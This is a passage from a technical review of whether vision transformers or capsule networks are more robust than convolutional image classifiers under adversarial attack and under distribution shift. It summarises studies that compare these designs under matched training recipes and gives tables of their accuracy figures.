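Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, found a similar result by filtering the attacked images. They removed all but the lowest frequencies, then gradually restored the higher ones, measuring accuracy at each step. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ordinary convolutional networks rose to about 40% as the objects became recognisable, then fell to zero once the medium and high frequencies of the perturbation were restored. The accuracy of transformers started to fall at lower frequencies and also ended at zero.

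Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out the harmful frequencies as a defence. In their test, this recovered only about 40% accuracy for convolutional networks, and an attacker who knew about the filter could put the perturbation into the frequencies it lets through.

Training also changed which frequencies were harmful. After Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 adversarially, the harmful frequencies were low and medium, much as in the transformers, although the network still used the same small filters.

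## Convolutional networks and transformers under equal training

The direct way to test how much an ordinary classifier would gain from giving up convolution is to replace convolution with something else, train both networks the same way, and see which failures remain. Proofs and frequency experiments can't show how large that gain would be.

Early studies reported that vision transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks, both under attack and under changed conditions. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that the models being compared differed in more than architecture. The studies typically compared a ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, with a ViT-B, with about 86 million. The training images, the number of passes through them and the augmentation often differed too.

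Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about 22 million weights, trained only on ImageNet. After 100 passes through the training images, ResNet-50 reached 76.9% accuracy and DeiT-S reached 76.8%. DeiT-S overfits without strong augmentation, so its training recipe included RandAugment (which applies random transformations), MixUp (which blends two images and their labels) and CutMix. The standard ResNet-50 recipe uses none of these, so Bai and colleagues also tried parts of the transformer's recipe on ResNet-50 to see how much of any gap between the models they would close.

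### Under attack

Without adversarial training, DeiT-S was slightly more robust than ResNet-50 to extremely small perturbations. With a budget of about a quarter of a brightness step, it classified 22.1% of images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 17.8% for ResNet-50. At the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, both scored 0%.

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks on images altered by a one-step attack. DeiT-S at first learned almost nothing, and reached only about 4% robust accuracy under a weak attack, because strong augmentation and adversarial perturbations together made the images too hard. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes raised this to about 44%. These are the results at a budget of 4/255:

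| Network | Activation function | Clean accuracy | Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

GELU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU and is the usual choice in transformers. ReLU's slope jumps from zero to one when its input becomes positive, while GELU's slope changes gradually, which makes adversarial training work better. With ReLU, ResNet-50 trailed the transformer by nine points. Replacing ReLU with GELU eliminated the gap without changing any of the convolutions.

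The two networks' training recipes still differed in some details, and using one recipe for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage. When Bai and colleagues adversarially trained DeiT-S with ResNet-50's recipe, its clean accuracy fell to 59.9% and its accuracy under the 100-step attack to 31.9%. When they gave ResNet-50 the transformer's optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), adversarial training collapsed. "Equal training" can mean the same recipe for both networks or the best recipe for each, and the two definitions can favour different networks.

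Patch attacks gave a similar result. An attacker could paste up to four textured patches over at most 10% of the image, and neither network had adversarial training. ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S 47.7%, but only DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which pastes rectangles from other images into the training images. CutMix alone raised ResNet-50 to 49.1%, and CutMix with RandAugment raised it to 52.4%. With ten patches instead of four, the ResNet-50 trained with both was still 5.6 points ahead of DeiT-S.

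### Better recipes for both designs

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, so its results may understate what convolutional networks can do. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compares ViT-S, a small vision transformer, with ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, and with Isotropic ConvNeXt, a design halfway between the two. Like a vision transformer, Isotropic ConvNeXt cuts the image into 16×16-pixel patches and keeps the same grid of patches throughout, but it relates the patches by convolution instead of attention. It has almost exactly as many weights as ViT-S.

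Singh and colleagues improved the adversarial training one step at a time. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Training | ConvNeXt-T | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, simple augmentation, 50 passes | 37.1% | 31.7% | 31.8% |
| Starting from an ordinarily trained network | 41.6% | 38.9% | 39.1% |
| With heavy augmentation as well | 46.5% | 38.5% | 39.2% |
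| With 300 passes instead of 50 | 48.6% | 44.2% | 44.0% |
| The full recipe, with a convolutional first stage | 49.5% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

The better training recipe added 11.5 points to ConvNeXt-T and 12.2 to ViT-S, more than twice the gap between the two models. The last two columns come closest to showing the effect of replacing attention with convolution and changing nothing else. They differ by at most 0.7 points in the first four rows.

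For the last row, Singh and colleagues used several small convolutions, each with a stride of two, instead of the single step that cuts the image into patches. The added convolutions made ViT-S 4.1 points more robust, which suggests that convolution is not the source of the weakness.

The new first stage helped even more against types of attack that were not used in training, and Singh and colleagues say they don't know why. Under attacks that limit the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel value, the robust accuracy of ViT-S rose from 37.5% to 50.4%, and that of ConvNeXt-T from 38.0% to 48.4%.

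There was no clear winner among the larger networks either. With the convolutional first stage, ConvNeXt-B reached 56.1% accuracy against the attack used in training, and ViT-B reached 54.7%. When the limit was on the perturbation's overall size, ViT-B led by 56.3% to 49.1%.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, tested 55 networks in a benchmark called ARES-Bench. It includes adversarially trained ConvNeXts and Swin transformers of similar sizes, again at 4/255 under AutoAttack:

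| Size | ConvNeXt (convolutional) | Swin (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 54.3% | 55.6% |
| Base | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| Large | 60.1% | 62.3% |

Swin beat ConvNeXt in every comparison, but by at most 2.2 points, or 22 of the 1,000 test images. By comparison, adding MixUp to the small Swin's training raised its robust accuracy by 5.2 points. A plain ViT-B scored 49.7%, well below the base-size Swin and ConvNeXt, so the two transformers differed far more from each other than Swin did from ConvNeXt.

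Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about the cause. In their introduction, they credit Swin's hierarchical design and self-attention with helping adversarial training to use global features. In their discussion of the results, they mainly credit features that modern convolutional networks share, such as patches, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalisation layers. The small gaps fit the second explanation better.

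Adversarial perturbations made for a convolutional network or a transformer fooled other networks of the same type more often than networks of the other type. The two designs seem to have partly different weaknesses, even when they are about equally robust.

### Under changed conditions

The case for transformers is stronger when nobody is attacking. In Bai and colleagues' first comparison, DeiT-S led ResNet-50 by 9.0 points on ImageNet-A, the photographs selected for being hard, by 9.9 on the damaged images of ImageNet-C, and by 4.7 on Stylized-ImageNet, whose photographs have had their texture replaced. They then tried to remove this lead by improving ResNet-50's training:

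| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C error (mCE, lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 3.2% | 57.9% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's recipe | 4.5% | 55.6% | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 6.3% | 52.3% | 10.8% |
| ResNet-50, taught by DeiT-S | 5.2% | 54.2% | 9.8% |
| DeiT-S | 12.2% | 48.0% | 13.0% |

The researchers changed one part of ResNet-50's training recipe at a time to find the best version. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden steps helped slightly. The transformer's optimiser made ResNet-50 worse, so they kept the original optimiser. RandAugment with MixUp was the best combination of augmentations they tried. DeiT-S still led ResNet-50 by 5.9, 4.3 and 2.2 points.

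They also tried distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's class probabilities. A ResNet-50 taught by DeiT-S remained far less robust than its teacher. When they reversed the roles, DeiT-S was much more robust than the ResNet-50 that taught it. They also built a hybrid by feeding the output of a ResNet-18 into a small transformer. It beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet, but did not match a pure transformer.

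Bai and colleagues conclude that self-attention is the key to robustness under changed conditions, but they understate the effect of the training recipe when they describe it as subtle. The best recipe closed about a third of the gap between the convolutional network and the transformer on ImageNet-A, and more than half of it on the other two tests. The transformer still kept a substantial lead after every change they made to the training, and a smaller pair of networks showed the same pattern.

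The lead on ImageNet-A overstates the transformer's advantage, because that dataset contains only photographs that ResNet-50s had got wrong. In a longer experiment, with 300 training passes, ResNet-50 scored 8.8% on ImageNet-A and DeiT-S scored 19.2%, but ResNet-101, a deeper version of the same convolutional design, scored 17.6%. ResNet-101 is twice the size of DeiT-S but about equally accurate on ordinary photographs. DeiT-S led ResNet-101 by only 1.6 points on ImageNet-A, compared with 3.0 on ImageNet-C and 3.2 on Stylized-ImageNet. The last two figures are better evidence of a real advantage.

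### Is it the attention?

Besides using attention, a transformer starts from large patches and has fewer activation and normalisation steps in each block than a ResNet. Bai and colleagues changed all of these features at once.

A year later, two of them helped to take the design apart. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, trained every network in their main comparison with the same 300-pass DeiT recipe, and gave ResNets some of the transformer's other features. They started from a version with depthwise convolution, in which each filter covers only one feature map, so that large filters don't cost much computation. They then made three changes:

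1. Replace the first layers with a single step that cuts the image into 16×16 patches.
2. Enlarge the filters from 3×3 to as much as 11×11, so that each one covers more of the image.
3. Keep only one activation and one normalisation step in each block, instead of three of each.

| Network | Ordinary ImageNet accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error (mCE) | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
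| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 9.9% | 51.2% | 27.7% |
| ResNet with depthwise convolution | 79.7% | 10.6% | 50.1% | 29.1% |
| The same, with patches | 78.5% | 17.0% | 44.3% | 32.0% |
| The same, with all three changes | 79.4% | 18.6% | 42.3% | 33.0% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8% | 29.1% |

The network with all three changes contains no attention, yet it and three other convolutional variants did better than DeiT-S on every test of changed conditions. Large patches alone closed about four fifths of the gap on ImageNet-C. But they also make a network sensitive to one-pixel shifts, so they can help with noise and fog but do harm when the camera moves slightly.

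Wang and colleagues also repeated the distillation experiment, with DeiT-S as the teacher. The ResNet with depthwise convolution still had an error of 50.8% on ImageNet-C. With the three changes, its error was 41.2%, lower than the teacher's. Bai and colleagues had correctly taken the failure of distillation as a sign that the architecture mattered, but the features the ResNet lacked can be added to convolutional networks too.

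The study doesn't cover ImageNet-A, where DeiT-S had its largest lead over ResNet-50. It also doesn't establish why the changes work. Larger filters let a convolutional network combine more distant parts of an image, as attention does, so this ability may well help even if attention isn't the only way to get it.

The best first stage depends on the kind of failure. Wang and colleagues found that a stack of small convolutions was more accurate on ordinary photographs than a first stage that splits the image into patches, but had a higher error on ImageNet-C (48.4% versus 44.3%). Singh and colleagues trained their networks against adversarial attacks and found the small convolutions more robust.

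### The best version of each design

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object to matching the training recipes at all. They argue that shortening DeiT-S's training to 100 passes over the data and removing some of its regularisation made it considerably less accurate, so the comparison is little help in choosing a network. They instead compared existing networks trained with their designers' own recipes, after pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21K.

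The convolutional network ConvNeXt-L and the transformer Swin-L have almost the same number of weights. Swin-L scored higher on ImageNet-A (59.5% to 58.2%), while ConvNeXt-L scored higher on paintings and other renditions (64.6% to 64.2%) and on sketches (50.1% to 48.9%). Pinto and colleagues found no overall winner.

They also tested the common explanation that attention, because it covers the whole image, learns better features. Each training image consisted of a handwritten digit beside a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. After training, they randomised one half at a time:

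| Network | Accuracy with random digits | Accuracy with random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 48.2% | 99.9% |
| Swin-L | 48.7% | 99.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 52.8% | 95.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. All three networks relied on the digit and largely ignored the vehicle, although attention could easily have used both. The digit is the simpler cue and was enough to lower the loss, so this result fits the discrimination claim better than the convolution claim.

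The results for texture were less uniform. On pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, ViT-L/16 had the highest accuracy of the 13 networks tested, 47.2%. The lowest, 27.0%, was also from a transformer, Swin-B, and all the convolutional networks fell in between. Attention may reduce reliance on texture in some designs, but it doesn't guarantee this.

For unseen classes, some of the transformers' apparent advantage came from the choice of score. Researchers had often used the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on whether known or unknown images count as the positives. A ResNet-50 variant scored 23.3 and the much larger ViT-L/16 scored 64.6 with unknown images as the positives, but they scored 90.2 and 97.9 with known images as the positives. The AUROC doesn't depend on this choice, and was 65.2% for the ResNet-50 variant and 90.6% for ViT-L/16. The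 ResNet-50 variant was still worse, but ConvNeXt-XL, a newer convolutional network, reached 90.0%, almost as high as the best transformer.

The ARES results support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues averaged accuracy over ten datasets, three close to ordinary ImageNet and seven with changed conditions. (For ImageNet-C they used 100% minus the mCE.) Among networks given standard training on ImageNet alone, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L had the highest average, 51.0%, and the best transformer reached 47.1%. Pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21K raised the transformer ViT-L from 35.4% to 57.4%, equal to ConvNeXt-L with the same pre-training. This 22-point gain is far larger than the 3.9-point gap between the best networks of the two families without pre-training.

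### Newer evidence

*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how transformers fail, still claims that transformers cope better than convolutional networks with natural changes, largely because self-attention favours shape over texture. It agrees that the two designs are about equally open to adversarial attack. The claim about natural changes relies on an earlier study in which vision transformers reached 28.1% on ImageNet-A and comparable convolutional networks reached 6.5%. Those convolutional networks were ResNet variants, and the review's comparison of the two families does not discuss the modified ResNets of Wang and colleagues or the ConvNeXt results.

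The review also reports that vision transformers lost much more accuracy than ResNets under attacks on an image's phase, even when the changes were imperceptible. These attacks slightly shift the waves that make up an image instead of altering pixel values directly. Mondal and Jagtap attribute the larger loss to attention's reliance on global structure, which they also credit for robustness to natural changes.

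*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) also reports an advantage for transformers. Three of them, including Swin-B and ViT-B/16, relied more on robust features than the convolutional networks did. But it notes that EfficientNet, which is convolutional, can achieve comparable robustness on standard benchmarks. Convolution itself is therefore unlikely to be why the other convolutional networks did worse.

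*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (August 2026) tested attention more directly by changing its structure inside vision transformers. The largest change was half the difference normally found between networks trained by distillation and by fine-tuning. Among networks of matched skill, robustness to changed conditions did not follow the change in structure. This counts against the idea that particular patterns of attention make a transformer robust, though a larger change might have had an effect. The experiment did not compare attention with convolution.

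### Capsule networks

Capsule networks are another proposed replacement, motivated by a different complaint about convolutional networks. In 2014 Geoffrey Hinton called pooling "a big mistake" and its success "a disaster", according to KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014). In a fuller transcript, *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016), he explains that when the pooling windows don't overlap, the network loses valuable information about where things are. He wanted the network to keep track of position so that it could check how the parts of an object fit together. Azulay and Weiss had almost the opposite complaint, since they wanted the final answer not to depend on position at all.

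Hinton developed the argument in a 2020 keynote, which TechTalks' *Understanding the limits of CNNs, one of AI's greatest achievements* reports. Convolution handles objects that move sideways, but not rotation or changes of size, so the network needs training images of every object at many angles and sizes. A person can still recognise a familiar object when it is ten times as large and turned by 60 degrees. Computer graphics handles such changes easily because it stores where each part sits relative to the whole. A car's wheel, for example, keeps the same place on the car from any viewpoint. Hinton wanted networks to run this process in reverse, from the image to the parts and their arrangement.

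A capsule is a group of units that passes a vector to the next layer. This vector can record a part's position, size and orientation as well as whether the part is present. The network uses each part's vector to predict where the whole object should be, then checks which predictions agree.

Suppose the eyes of a face lie 10 units above its centre and the mouth 10 units below. If the network finds eyes at a height of 40 and a mouth at 20, both predict a centre at 30, which is good evidence for a face. If the eyes and mouth are swapped, the eyes predict a centre at 10 and the mouth predicts 50, so the evidence is poor. A network that only recorded the presence of eyes and a mouth could not tell the two pictures apart. Dynamic routing is the procedure that sends each part's output to the wholes it agrees with.

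Many researchers came to believe that this would make capsule networks more robust. Hinton also took adversarial examples as evidence that convolutional networks use very different information from people, and said he "would like to think" that the missing frames of reference were linked to such examples.

Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, tested the belief by taking the design apart. They identified five differences from an ordinary convolutional network:

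- learned transformations that turn each part into a prediction about the whole;
- dynamic routing;
- a "squashing" function that limits the length of each vector;
- a different classification loss;
- an extra loss that rewards the network for reconstructing the image.

They then measured how each one affected robustness to changes such as rotation and scaling, the recognition of overlapping digits, and how meaningfully the network's internal numbers described an image. The transformations and dynamic routing, the two parts that carry out Hinton's idea, could make the network less robust. Some other parts helped. A simple convolutional network could be more robust than the capsule network.

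*Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), which builds on the same work, cites other tests in which every routing algorithm proposed until then did worse than uniform or random routing. Uniform routing sends each part's output equally to every possible whole, so it makes no use of agreement. If it works better, the benefits of capsule networks can't come from routing by agreement, at least in the versions researchers had built.

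These results count against the existing capsule networks more than against Hinton's criticism. Convolutional networks do have trouble with unfamiliar viewpoints, and a better way of representing parts and wholes might still help. Gu and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks, which are a separate question because a network can handle rotated digits well and still be easy to fool with a small perturbation. *RobCaps* (Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to attacks and examined which properties of the two designs contribute to robustness.
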